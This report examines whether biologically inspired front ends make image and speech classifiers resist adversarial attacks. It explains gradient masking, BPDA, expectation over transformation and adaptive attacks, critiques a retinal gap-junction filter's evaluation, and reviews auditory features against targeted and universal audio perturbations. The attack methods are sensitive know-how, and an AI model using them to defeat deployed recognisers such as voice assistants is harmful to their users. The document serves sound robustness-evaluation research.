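$$\nabla_x L\big(h(g(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(h(z), y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

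For rounding, this means treating the slope as one, which is roughly true on average over many pixels. The stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over $n$ independent draws $r_i$ of the front end's random values, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

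$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(h(g_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(h(g_{r_i}(x)), y\big).$$

The attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the values it will take when the model classifies the finished image. Drawing from that distribution ten times at each step of the attack was enough to defeat a defence that randomly switched off neurons.

When a front end runs a long computation in a loop, evaluators can use a stand-in for the entire loop. They can also search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the resulting images unchanged. They then don't need to differentiate through the loop.

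Some attacks work only from the model's outputs, without using its gradients. The most direct version nudges each pixel value up and down and compares the losses. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a single step would take 6,144 runs of the model. Practical versions nudge many values at once. Square Attack, a widely used alternative, makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help.

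### The defences that failed

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, within the budgets in the original papers. Five of the seven transformed the input before it reached the classifier, as a perceptual front end does.

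| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel value as a row of on-off units | 50% | 0% |
| The same encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Best of five image transformations, including JPEG compression | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards likelier pixel values with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

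Adversarial training without the encoding in the second row kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the model weaker. The designers had trained the model on examples from an attack that the encoding impeded, so it never learned to resist a better one. Their own results contained a clue to this, since perturbations made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack, which had more information, reduced it only to 80%.

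The paper that introduced the resizing defence ruled out averaging over many random patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used this method to make the classifier give the answer they had chosen on every image.

After this, researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defence papers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined 13 published defences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and broke all 13. For most, accuracy fell to that of a comparable baseline model, such as an undefended one.

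The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had optimised a loss that could rise without bringing the model closer to an error. For front ends, the most important advice is to attack the whole system, including the preprocessing wherever possible. Tramèr and colleagues also found that no single strategy worked against all 13 defences, and concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. Later failures fit this pattern, including a multi-resolution image defence that other researchers broke.

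### Smooth front ends can mask gradients too

Many perceptual front ends consist of smooth filters, but a front end can resist gradient attacks even when every part of it is differentiable. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) describe an example in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. Their front end was a small convolutional network with a skip connection, which carries the input past the intermediate layers and normally helps gradients to flow. They attached it to a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and gave the front end at most one pass of adversarial training with a tiny learning rate.

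On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classifier with this front end kept its clean accuracy of 91%. An $L_\infty$ attack of 8/255 gave the following results:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps from each of 5 starting points | 88% |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 75% |
| Square Attack | 1% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from outputs | 5% |
| PGD with the identity function as a stand-in for the front end | 0% |

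Without the front end, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. So the front end offered no protection, even though an evaluator using the exact gradient and a reasonable attack would have reported 88% accuracy. The same recipe worked on every dataset and architecture that Boytsov and colleagues tried. They don't fully explain why the gradient becomes so misleading, but their results are a reason to try a stand-in gradient even when the exact one is available.

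In this example, the gradient-free attacks revealed the problem. Boytsov and colleagues then built three such models and had the system pick one at random for each query. Together, these two weak defences defeated almost all the standard attacks. Accuracy was 74% under Square Attack and 70% under the full AutoAttack combination, but the stand-in attack still reduced it to 3%. The gap widened when they used adversarially trained classifiers, with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under perturbations computed on the classifiers without their front ends.

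### What counts as a good test now

AutoAttack remains the usual first test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) and a 2026 study of activation functions treat it as the remedy for misleading PGD results, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls it a standard. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* also notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse once researchers tested them with AutoAttack. It runs two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and finally Square Attack. It runs each attack only on the images where the earlier ones failed.

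However, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the best-known leaderboard built on AutoAttack, excludes many of the systems this report covers. It rules out models whose gradients are generally zero, models with any randomness, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input. These restrictions closely match the three ways of spoiling a gradient. Croce and colleagues exclude such models because, they say, no standard test works reliably on them. A front end that converts sound into discrete nerve impulses, or adds noise as VOneNet does, would not qualify.

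AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an eligible model. One leaderboard entry's accuracy fell from the 52.4% its designers reported to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times. They added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reached.

No equivalent standard has emerged for the excluded systems. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey combined with a testing tool, finds that no single procedure covers both deterministic and random defences, let alone models that take several kinds of input. It also describes a recent case in which software computed incorrect gradients through defences that clean up images with a diffusion model. Better practice is therefore to combine a standard set of attacks with attacks built for the defence. *Mitigating Black-Box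 Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) does this for a defence against attackers who can only query the model. It tests the defence with EOT and a second adaptive attack, and treats the more successful attack as the main result. It also notes that averaging removes random error but leaves any consistent error in the direction the attacker follows.

An attack also needs enough computing time. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a benchmark for testing attacks. It gives each attack the same number of passes through the model and keeps the best perturbation found instead of the last one. The original version, *AttackBench* (2024), allowed 2,000 passes, enough for about 1,000 steps of a simple gradient attack. Many tests of biologically inspired models use far fewer.

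### A worked case: the gap-junction filter

Light-sensitive cells in the retina connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, channels that let electric current pass directly from one cell to the next. Yue, Zhang and colleagues, in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, built a front end from this circuit and called it the G-filter. It has one simulated cell for each pixel, whose voltage $V_i$ obeys

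$$c_m \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i - E_L) + g_{\text{gap}}\sum_j (V_j - V_i) + I_i^{\text{photo}}.$$

Here $c_m$ is the cell's capacitance, $g_L$ is the conductance of its leak channel, and $E_L$ is the voltage the leak pulls the cell towards. The sum runs over the cell's immediate neighbours, up to four, and $g_{\text{gap}}$ sets how strongly they are coupled. The pixel's brightness determines the current $I_i^{\text{photo}}$. After simulating 300 milliseconds, the filter takes each cell's largest absolute voltage and rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1. None of these parameters change during training.

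Yue and colleagues trained three networks on filtered greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures, in some runs adding salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels). They tested the networks with FGSM at a budget of 0.015 and with 30 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03, or about 8 on the 0-255 brightness scale.

| Accuracy with the G-filter | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
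| FGSM | 56.94% | 70.89% | 56.04% |
| PGD | 47.52% | 68.41% | 43.61% |
| FGSM, after training with noise | 75.71% | 69.92% | 79.44% |
| PGD, after training with noise | 83.09% | 69.13% | 84.98% |

Networks defended by JPEG compression or coarser pixel values scored only about 10% under PGD. The undefended networks scored about 89% on clean images, so the best results in the bottom row seem to show almost complete protection.

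The way Yue and colleagues made the perturbations undermines this reading. According to their methods section, they computed the perturbations by feeding clean images straight to the networks, and only then passed the perturbed images through the filter. The attack therefore left the filter out of both the forward and backward passes, much like the weakened version of BPDA that Athalye and colleagues warned about. Yue and colleagues took this procedure from the earlier study of five image transformations, where accuracy with the best transformation fell from over 60% to 0% under an adapted attack.

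The table also shows that, after training with noise, two of the three networks did better against PGD than against FGSM, although PGD had twice the budget and 30 steps instead of one. This is a warning sign, because a sound iterative attack with those advantages should be at least as effective as a single step. One likely explanation is that PGD's perturbations fit the unfiltered network so closely that they no longer worked once the filter had altered them.

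The equation suggests why the filter alters them so much. At a cell's peak voltage, $dV_i/dt$ is zero. If we treat all the cells as peaking together, we can solve for how strongly the filter passes a given spatial pattern, compared with a uniform change in brightness:

$$\frac{g_L}{g_L + \lambda\, g_{\text{gap}}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is 0 for uniform light and rises to 8 for a checkerboard of single pixels. With the paper's leak of 1.4 nanosiemens and coupling of 5 nanosiemens, the filter passes the checkerboard at only about one thirtieth of the strength of uniform light, so it is mostly a blur. It removes much of the fine detail from perturbations computed without the filter, but an attacker who knows about the filter would use coarser patterns. The blur alone erases no spatial pattern completely, so a back end can learn to amplify what the filter weakened.

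Yue and colleagues offer a different, geometric explanation. They measured how large a perturbation DeepFool, an attack that seeks the nearest error, needed to fool each model. The G-filter ranked second of the five models on this measure, but DeepFool took more than ten times as many iterations to fool it. They infer that the filter creates a deep well around each image that an attacker struggles to escape. But a longer search doesn't show that the nearest error is further away. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

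### The attack that went through the filter

Yue and colleagues tested their own filter by rewriting it as an equivalent recurrent network with 600 layers, one for each half-millisecond of simulated time. This version is differentiable, so they could compute gradients through it for the FGSM and PGD attacks. The gain in robustness disappeared, and the perturbations looked like those that fool an unprotected network. The researchers conclude that gap junctions are "likely to mask the true gradient", which they attribute to nonlinear operations.

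That candid admission should replace the headline figures as the paper's result on white-box robustness. The 47.52%, 68.41% and 43.61% were measured against an attacker who doesn't know that the filter exists. The filter does beat JPEG compression against that attacker, which may matter where attackers are careless or can't find out about the filter.

Yue and colleagues reply that the cortex sends no feedback to the retina, and that our visual system probably uses this to protect itself. Their model therefore lets no error signal travel from the network back into the filter. This is a reasonable way to model how the brain learns, but it doesn't constrain an attacker, who can run backpropagation on their own copy of the system whether or not the deployed one sends signals backwards. To do this, the attacker needs the filter's equation and parameters, and the paper gives both.

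Keeping the equation secret would help only a little. An attacker who can query the system can estimate gradients from its outputs. One who can record the filter's outputs for a set of images can train a stand-in for the filter. Guo and colleagues fitted a stand-in to a monkey's visual cortex and used it to disrupt real neurons, even though no feedback path runs from the cortex to the retina.

Yue and colleagues add that a real retina is far more nonlinear than their filter and should therefore be more robust, but they don't test this. More nonlinearity would also make the gradient harder to use, so a higher score under the same kind of attack would not show whether the front end had stopped the attack or hidden the gradient.

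### Four checks

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a masked gradient. These signs and the later failures suggest four checks for any claim that a front end resists attack.

1. **The gradient passes through the front end.** The attacker should run the real front end forwards and differentiate through it, or use a stand-in where that is impossible. After Boytsov's result, a careful evaluator tries a stand-in for smooth front ends too. Perturbations computed on the back end alone are a useful extra test, but they can't replace this one.

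2. **The attack averages over any randomness.** It should use enough draws that adding more no longer lowers accuracy. Some random front ends fail even without this precaution: Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that most random preprocessing defences contain too little randomness to withstand ordinary PGD.

3. **Larger budgets drive accuracy to zero.** With an $L_\infty$ budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. If accuracy levels off above that, the attack is failing. The front ends that Boytsov and colleagues built still had some accuracy left when the attacker could change every pixel to any value at all.

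4. **Gradient-free attacks do no better than gradient attacks.** They have less information, so they should normally be weaker. Boytsov and colleagues confirmed this on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with no front end, which kept 42% accuracy under PGD and 53% when the attack had to estimate its gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied the same check to several families of classifiers and found masking in one of them. A related comparison uses perturbations made on other models. In *Fluently Lying* (2026), these had no effect on an object detector that white-box attacks badly disrupted, which is evidence against masking.

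Failing a check is strong evidence that the reported robust accuracy is too high, but passing is weaker evidence that it is correct. Random selection among Boytsov's models, for example, weakened the gradient-free attacks, so the fourth check would have missed the problem. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against the common practice of relying on the original warning signs alone, because some models that hide their gradients show none of them.

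## Do auditory-inspired features make speech systems harder to attack?

Engineers have built models of the ear into speech recognisers since the 1980s, but few have tested them against deliberate attacks. Shah and Raj trained recognisers on several auditory features and attacked each one. Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, did the same for the small network that detects a voice assistant's wake word. In both studies, the best auditory versions were harder to attack. The details of how each feature works make it much less clear that the resemblance to hearing was the reason.

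### From waveform to log-mel spectrogram

A recording sampled at 16 kHz has 16,000 numbers per second. The software cuts it into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new frame about every 10 milliseconds, and fades each frame towards its edges. A Fourier transform then gives the frame's spectrum, which is the strength of each frequency in it. The spectra are placed side by side to form a spectrogram.

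A common version of the mel scale, which sets the width of the bands, converts a frequency $f$ in hertz to

$$\text{Mel}(f) = 2595\,\log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right).$$

Triangular filters spaced evenly on the mel scale each add up the energy in one band. Frequencies up to 8,000 Hz span 2,840 mels, and the halfway point is at about 1,770 Hz, so half of the filters cover the lowest 22% of the frequency range. The final step takes the logarithm of each band's energy, so doubling the energy raises the result by the same amount whether the band was loud or quiet.

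Log-mel is already a crude model of hearing. Stern's *Applying physiologically-motivated models of auditory processing to automatic speech recognition* describes its triangular filters as rough auditory filters and its logarithm as an imitation of how people judge loudness. Most of the comparisons below therefore set a simple auditory model against more detailed ones. The exception is Shah and Raj's additional test of a plain log spectrogram, which omits the filters.

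Older recognisers also applied a cosine transform to the log-mel values and typically kept only the first 13 results. These are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the smooth outline of the spectrum but not its finer detail.

### What the auditory features change

The gammatone spectrogram swaps the triangles for filters shaped more like those of the inner ear. A gammatone filter responds to a click with a tone that swells and dies away:

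$$g(t) = t^{L-1}\,e^{-2\pi b t}\cos(2\pi f_c t).$$

Here $f_c$ is the centre frequency, $L$ is usually 4, and $b$ sets the filter's width, which comes from listening experiments. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022), which uses gammatone features to detect attacks rather than resist them, gives the bandwidth at frequency $f$ as $f/9.26 + 24.7$ hertz, or about 133 Hz at 1,000 Hz and 457 Hz at 4,000 Hz. Shah and Raj scale each filter so that its weights sum to one, then take the cube root of the output instead of the logarithm.

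The full definition of their difference of gammatones, with $G_\alpha$ for the bank of wider filters, $i$ for the filter and $j$ for the frequency bin, is

$$\bar G_d[i,j] = \frac{G_1[i,j] - G_\alpha[i,j]}{\sum_{j'} \max\big(G_1[i,j'] - G_\alpha[i,j'],\,0\big)}.$$

The weights in each bank sum to one, so the weights of the difference sum to zero. The resulting filter gives no output when all the frequencies it covers are equally strong, and a positive output when its own frequency stands out. This should help against a broad hiss, but it doesn't guarantee protection from an attacker. The positive weights sum to 1 and the negative weights to −1, so the absolute weights add up to twice those of a plain gammatone filter. An attacker can raise the output through the centre of the filter or lower it through the flanks.

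The biology is also ambiguous. Stern notes that in the auditory nerve, one tone can suppress the response to another even when the first is too quiet to hear alone. This lateral suppression sharpens contrast between frequencies, but it does not serve to filter out inaudible sound.

Frequency masking comes closer to one. A loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, and the masking threshold is the level that a sound must reach to be heard over everything else playing at that moment. Shah and Raj compute it for each frame as follows:

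1. Measure the level of each frequency bin in decibels, and shift the whole frame so that the loudest bin is at 96 dB.
2. Smooth the levels by adding to each bin the power of its two neighbours.
3. Convert frequencies to the Bark scale, a perceptual scale similar in purpose to mel.
4. Calculate the threshold that each bin $i$, with level $p_i$ and Bark value $b_i$, imposes on every other bin $j$:

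$$T_{ij} = p_i - 6.025 - 0.275\,b_i - s_{ij},$$

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} 27\,(b_i - b_j) & \text{if } b_j < b_i,\\ \big(27 - 0.37\max(p_i - 40,\,0)\big)(b_j - b_i) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

5. Add up the thresholds from all the bins, as powers rather than decibels, together with the quietest level audible in silence.
6. Set every bin below the total to zero, and take the cube root of the rest.

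(The paper prints $s_{ij}$ with its sign reversed, which would make the threshold rise with distance.) Masking spreads mostly to higher frequencies. A sound of 80 dB at Bark 10, for example, produces a masking threshold of 71 dB at its own frequency, 59 dB one Bark higher and 44 dB one Bark lower.

The usual procedure picks out the prominent sounds and lets only those act as maskers. Shah and Raj skip this step and let every frequency bin mask every other. That adds terms to the sum, so it tends to raise the masking threshold and delete some speech that a listener could hear.

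Power-normalised coefficients also include a noise suppressor. Computing them starts with pre-emphasis, a filter that boosts high frequencies, and a gammatone bank. The software then averages the power in each channel over several frames, estimates the slowly changing background from the lower edge of that average, and subtracts it. It next imitates temporal masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one just after it. When a channel drops well below its recent peak, the software replaces its value with a fixed proportion of that peak. After some smoothing and a correction for overall loudness, it raises the result to the power 1/15. This compresses the sound so heavily that a tenfold increase in input raises the output by only 17%. With a cube root, the same increase would more than double the output.

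According to Stern, the power law's exponent came from fitting a model of how auditory nerve fibres respond to the onset of a sound. A power law also varies less than a logarithm when the input is very quiet. A further cosine transform turns the features into power-normalised cepstral coefficients (PNCCs).

### Why log-mel won

The designers of auditory-inspired features wanted speech recognisers that worked in noisy rooms. Stern describes three influential ear models from the 1980s. Seneff's imitated the adaptation and rapid gain control of the inner ear's hair cells, Ghitza's recorded when each channel crossed a series of thresholds, and Lyon's included lateral suppression. The models generally beat conventional features on noisy speech, though not always on clean speech. However, ordinary noise-compensation methods did equally well or better, and Seneff's model needed about 40 times as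 many multiplications as the conventional features. Recognisers of that period were also designed for features that followed a bell curve, and the ear models' outputs did not.

Interest in auditory-inspired features revived in the late 1990s, as computers got faster and recognisers dropped the bell-curve assumption. Stern reports an unpublished experiment with speech in white noise, in which a detailed simulation of the auditory nerve tolerated about 15 dB more noise than MFCCs at the same accuracy. The simulation needed roughly 250 times the computation. A much simpler chain of filters, rectifiers and smoothing gained about 10 dB with only twice the computation of MFCCs, so most of the benefit did not depend on physiological detail.

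*Power-Normalized Cepstral Coefficients (PNCC) for Robust Speech Recognition* (Kim and Stern, 2016) describes the best-known feature to come from this work. PNCC takes about 30% more computation than MFCCs. *Robust Cochlear-Model-Based Speech Recognition* (Russo, Stella and colleagues, 2019) compared PNCC with MFCCs and with a model of the cochlea. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, accuracy was 26.0% with MFCCs, 74.8% with PNCC and 72.3% with the cochlear model. At 0 dB, where noise and speech are equally strong, the cochlear model was twice as accurate as PNCC (34.8% against 17.4%). On clean speech, however, its accuracy was only 82.6%, against 91.6% for MFCCs.

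Deep networks then began to learn many of the features that people had designed by hand. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* treats a network's many layers as a learned transformation of the input followed by a simple classifier. Such a network can use the detail that MFCCs discard, and log-mel input, which keeps that detail, soon overtook MFCCs.

Auditory features still helped in noise for a while. *Should deep neural nets have ears?* (Castro Martinez, Moritz and Meyer, 2014) reports that they reduced errors by up to 21% relative to standard filterbank input on a noisy speech task. *Why do ASR Systems Despite Neural Nets Still Depend on Robust Features* (Castro Martinez and Schädler, 2016) found that a network given plain spectrograms and the full training set did almost as well as one given log-mel, but could not match Gabor features, which beat every other input even with 40% of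 the training data. Gabor features come from running two-dimensional filters over a log-mel spectrogram to pick out patterns in time and frequency, as some neurons in the auditory cortex do. *On the Relevance of Auditory-Based Gabor Features for Deep Learning* (Castro Martinez, Mallidi and Meyer, 2017) used 59 such filters. The subset tuned to the fastest changes, at about 16 to 25 Hz, cut errors by 11% to 56% relative to log-mel on three noisy tasks.

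The advantage is harder to find in systems that learn the whole task end to end. Robertson, Penn and Wang (2019), in *Exploring spectro-temporal features in end-to-end convolutional neural networks*, replaced mel filters with gammatone or Gabor filters and saw no significant improvement in recognising phones, the individual sounds of speech. *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform* (2018) reports that filters learned from the data beat mel filters on clean read speech. However, the learned filters may not differ much from mel filters. *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition* describes networks whose first-layer filters started with one of four perceptual spacings, including mel. In networks that started with one of the other three, the narrow filters ended up closer to mel spacing than to their starting point. Training 30 filters instead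 of leaving them fixed reduced the phone error rate only from 18.0% to 17.5%.

None of this work involved an attacker. It explains why a designer would choose log-mel for accuracy, but mel spacing could still be poor for security.

### Noise and attacks again part company

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) is the closest equivalent for speech to the standard image-corruption benchmark. It has 114 test conditions, including background noise, echoing rooms, distant microphones, accents, sound effects and white-box attacks. The main measure is WER degradation, the word error rate under a condition minus the rate on clean speech. A normalised version divides this by an estimate of how badly the condition damages speech quality, so mistakes on lightly distorted recordings count for more.

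The benchmark includes two types of attack. One uses PGD to build a separate perturbation for each recording, with signal-to-noise ratios between 10 and 40 dB. The other looks for a single universal perturbation that spoils many recordings. These are results for some of the English models:

| Model | Clean WER | Ordinary distortions (normalised degradation) | Universal attack (degradation) | Per-recording attack (degradation) |
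|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| Whisper large | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Whisper base | 9.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

Whisper large coped best with ordinary distortions. Wav2Vec 2.0 large coped worst of these five but did best under per-recording attacks. The rankings also differed between the two types of attack, since Whisper base was the hardest of the five to disrupt with a universal perturbation and the easiest to disrupt with one made for the recording. A front end that does well on one test in this table could easily do badly on another.

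Shah and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more robust, while more training data made little difference. They note that handcrafted features have fallen out of favour, even though these features, unlike training on noisy speech, don't require the designer to know what the noise will be. An attacker's noise is especially hard to predict, so it seems reasonable to try these features again.

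### Shah and Raj's experiment

Shah and Raj trained a 13-million-parameter Conformer, a speech network that combines attention with convolution, on each of nine features. The training data was 960 hours of English audiobooks from LibriSpeech. They also trained a Branchformer, a related design with 104 million parameters, on fewer features. They repeated this with 452 hours of TED talks and 917 hours of Spanish audiobooks. All filterbank features had 80 channels, so the back end could stay the same.

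On clean speech, the auditory features reduced accuracy little or not at all. Without a language model, the Conformer's WER was 5.25% with log-mel, 5.27% with difference of gammatones and 4.65% with plain gammatones. The masking feature, which deletes the most, had a WER of 5.71%. MFCCs and PNCCs, the features with the extra cosine transform, both had WERs above 8%, and Shah and Raj left them out of the attacks. On TED talks and Spanish audiobooks, difference of gammatones was slightly less accurate than log-mel.

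Under the first attack, untargeted PGD, difference of gammatones had the lowest WER degradation at every noise budget, and log-mel did worst. The plain log spectrogram came second, well ahead of the gammatone, masking and power-normalised features.

The second attack is targeted and hides its noise where a listener's ear would mask it. It is slow to run, so Shah and Raj used it on only 10 recordings. A low WER here means the attack worked.

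| Model and feature | Signal-to-noise ratio | WER against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Conformer, log-mel | 21.3 dB | 6.62% |
| Conformer, gammatone | 15.2 dB | 13.24% |
| Conformer, plain log spectrogram | 15.0 dB | 3.68% |
| Conformer, power-normalised | 13.4 dB | 8.09% |
| Conformer, masking | 10.8 dB | 19.12% |
| Conformer, gammatone and masking | 10.1 dB | 7.35% |
| Conformer, difference of gammatones | 8.6 dB | 0.00% |
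| Branchformer, log-mel | 25.1 dB | 5.15% |
| Branchformer, difference of gammatones | 13.6 dB | 11.03% |

The attack noise had about 9% of the amplitude of the speech when the Conformer used log-mel features, and 37%, roughly four times as much, when it used difference of gammatones. The attack on difference of gammatones still produced the attacker's phrase perfectly on all 10 recordings.

The noise levels are not strictly comparable, because some attacks succeeded more fully than others. On the Conformer, this probably exaggerates the advantage of difference of gammatones, since the attack on log-mel stopped with some words still wrong. On the Branchformer, it probably understates the advantage, yet the gap is still 11.5 dB, so unequal success can't explain the whole effect. However, the sample is tiny. All the error rates in the table fit a total of 136 target words, which would make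 the 6.62% for log-mel nine wrong words.

Shah and Raj argue that noise at 8.6 dB defeats the purpose of a hidden attack, since anyone listening would notice it. That's fair when someone is listening, but an attacker who plays a recording to a smart speaker in an empty house doesn't need to hide the noise.

### Is it the biology?

The plain log spectrogram's performance is the hardest result for the biological explanation to account for. It contains no model of the ear's filters, yet it beat most of the auditory features under PGD. Under the targeted attack, dropping the mel filters lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 21.3 to 15.0 dB, half the improvement that difference of gammatones achieved. The spectrograms with and without mel filters both use a logarithm, so compression can't be the cause. They differ in the filterbank and, as a result, in the number of input channels, which is about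 five times higher without the mel filters. Merging frequencies into mel bands may simply make attacks easier.

Gammatone filters did not clearly improve robustness over using no filters. The two performed equally well under the targeted attack, but gammatones did much worse under PGD. Comparing gammatone with log-mel doesn't isolate the effect of filter shape, because Shah and Raj also changed the compression.

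Lateral suppression has better support. Difference of gammatones did better than plain gammatones under both attacks, and the two features differ mainly in the subtraction. But by Shah and Raj's description, difference of gammatones also includes pre-emphasis, which plain gammatones lack. Adding pre-emphasis to plain gammatones could separate the two effects. It would also help to test a filter bank with the same zero-sum weights but widths unlike any in the ear. If that bank gave the same protection, contrast between frequencies would explain it, whether or not the filters resembled the ear's.

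Adding masking to gammatone filters helped against the attack that exploits masking, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 15.2 to 10.1 dB. It made little difference against PGD, which can put its noise anywhere. One would expect this if the filter removes noise where people can't hear it but leaves the recogniser just as sensitive to noise elsewhere.

Some of the apparent protection may also be gradient masking. Shah and Raj suspect this of the masking feature because it switches bins off abruptly. That feature had the highest WER under the targeted attack. Difference of gammatones may also mask gradients. Its subtraction can produce values close to zero even when the sound is loud, and the slope of a cube root grows without limit near zero. A few nearly silent channels could then dominate the gradient and send the attack in a poor direction. The subtraction can also produce negative values,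 and the paper doesn't specify how the software handles them. If it clips them to zero, those channels pass no gradient.

The targeted attack succeeded every time, so the gradient is at least somewhat useful to an attacker. The quietest noise that worked in this attack was at 8.6 dB, but a different attack might have succeeded with less. Shah and Raj did not try a stand-in gradient or a gradient-free attack. An easy first test would be to replace the cube root with a smoother curve during the backward pass.

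### The advantage in ordinary noise disappears in larger models

Shah and Raj also tested the trained models on the ordinary distortions in Speech Robust Bench. WER degradation favours a model that does worse on clean speech, so the last column below shows the average error rate on distorted recordings, calculated by adding the clean WER to the degradation.

| Model and feature (LibriSpeech) | Clean WER | Degradation | WER on distorted speech |
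|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer, log-mel | 5.25 | 23.73 | 28.98 |
| Conformer, plain log spectrogram | 4.66 | 21.93 | 26.59 |
| Conformer, difference of gammatones | 5.27 | 21.03 | 26.30 |
| Conformer, gammatone | 4.65 | 20.02 | 24.67 |
| Branchformer, log-mel | 3.66 | 16.54 | 20.20 |
| Branchformer, difference of gammatones | 3.12 | 16.93 | 20.05 |
| Branchformer, gammatone | 3.11 | 17.37 | 20.48 |

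With the small Conformer, gammatone filters cut error by more than four percentage points. With the larger Branchformer, the three features were within half a point of one another. On TED talks, log-mel had the smallest degradation (28.89, against 29.42 for gammatones and 30.72 for difference of gammatones), and on Spanish audiobooks it beat difference of gammatones by almost three points. The paper's summary, that gammatone features improve robustness, holds only for the Conformer, at least by this measure.

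The power-normalised features did little better than log-mel on the Conformer, with a degradation of 22.84, although their noise suppressor was designed for this kind of test. They did slightly worse than log-mel on the normalised measure.

The most likely explanation is that a larger network learns on its own what the feature provided to the small one, which would also fit the history of log-mel. This is a guess, because the two networks differ in design as well as size. If it's right, current recognisers with a billion parameters or more would gain nothing from gammatones in ordinary noise.

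Under the targeted attack, the gap between log-mel and difference of gammatones barely shrank, from 12.7 dB on the Conformer to 11.5 dB on the Branchformer, even though the advantage in noise vanished. Difference of gammatones may therefore protect against something that a larger network doesn't learn to ignore. But Ford and colleagues' test gives a reason for caution, because a defence that really moves errors further from the input should usually help in random noise too. Speech Robust Bench includes Gaussian white noise, but Shah and Raj publish only averages over all the distortions. The white-noise figures alone would be more informative.

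### A model of auditory cortex in a wake-word detector

A voice assistant runs a small network all the time to detect its wake word, and starts full speech recognition only after detecting it. Kavalerov and colleagues attacked their own implementation of a network design that Amazon researchers had published for Alexa. They compared it with a version that had a model of auditory cortex near its input.

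This model starts from an ordinary log-mel spectrogram and applies 48 fixed filters based on recordings from the auditory cortex of ferrets. Each filter responds to a ripple pattern with a particular speed (4 to 32 Hz), spacing (0.25 to 8 cycles per octave) and direction, up or down in frequency. Leaving out a scaling constant, its response to a ripple with spacing $y$ is

$$R(y) = \left(\frac{y}{\psi}\right)^2 e^{\,1 - (y/\psi)^2},$$

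where $\psi$ is the filter's preferred spacing. The response is 1 at the preferred spacing, about 0.2 at double that, and 0 for a spectrum with no ripples. Speech is full of such patterns and steady background noise has few of them. Kavalerov and colleagues hoped that an attacker would therefore have to make audible changes to the speech.

They used universal perturbations, which are the realistic choice for this target because an attacker in the room can't know in advance what people will say. They computed the perturbations through the whole network, including the cortical filters, using FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner each ran for 4,000 iterations. Each point in their results is an average of 12 trials, with four attempts on each of three trained copies of a network.

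At the same level of distortion, the perturbations always did less damage to the cortical network. Its advantage was clearest against FGSM and PGD. The noise made to attack the ordinary network was fairly steady, while the noise made for the cortical one pulsed and swept through frequencies. When Kavalerov and colleagues hid the attack in guitar-like plucks, it again did more damage to the ordinary network.

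The cortical detector's protection came with more missed wake words when false alarms were tightly limited. At one false alarm every 10 hours, it missed 10% of wake words, compared with 7% for the ordinary detector. At one false alarm per hour, both missed 5%. The stricter limit is more relevant because people leave these devices on all day.

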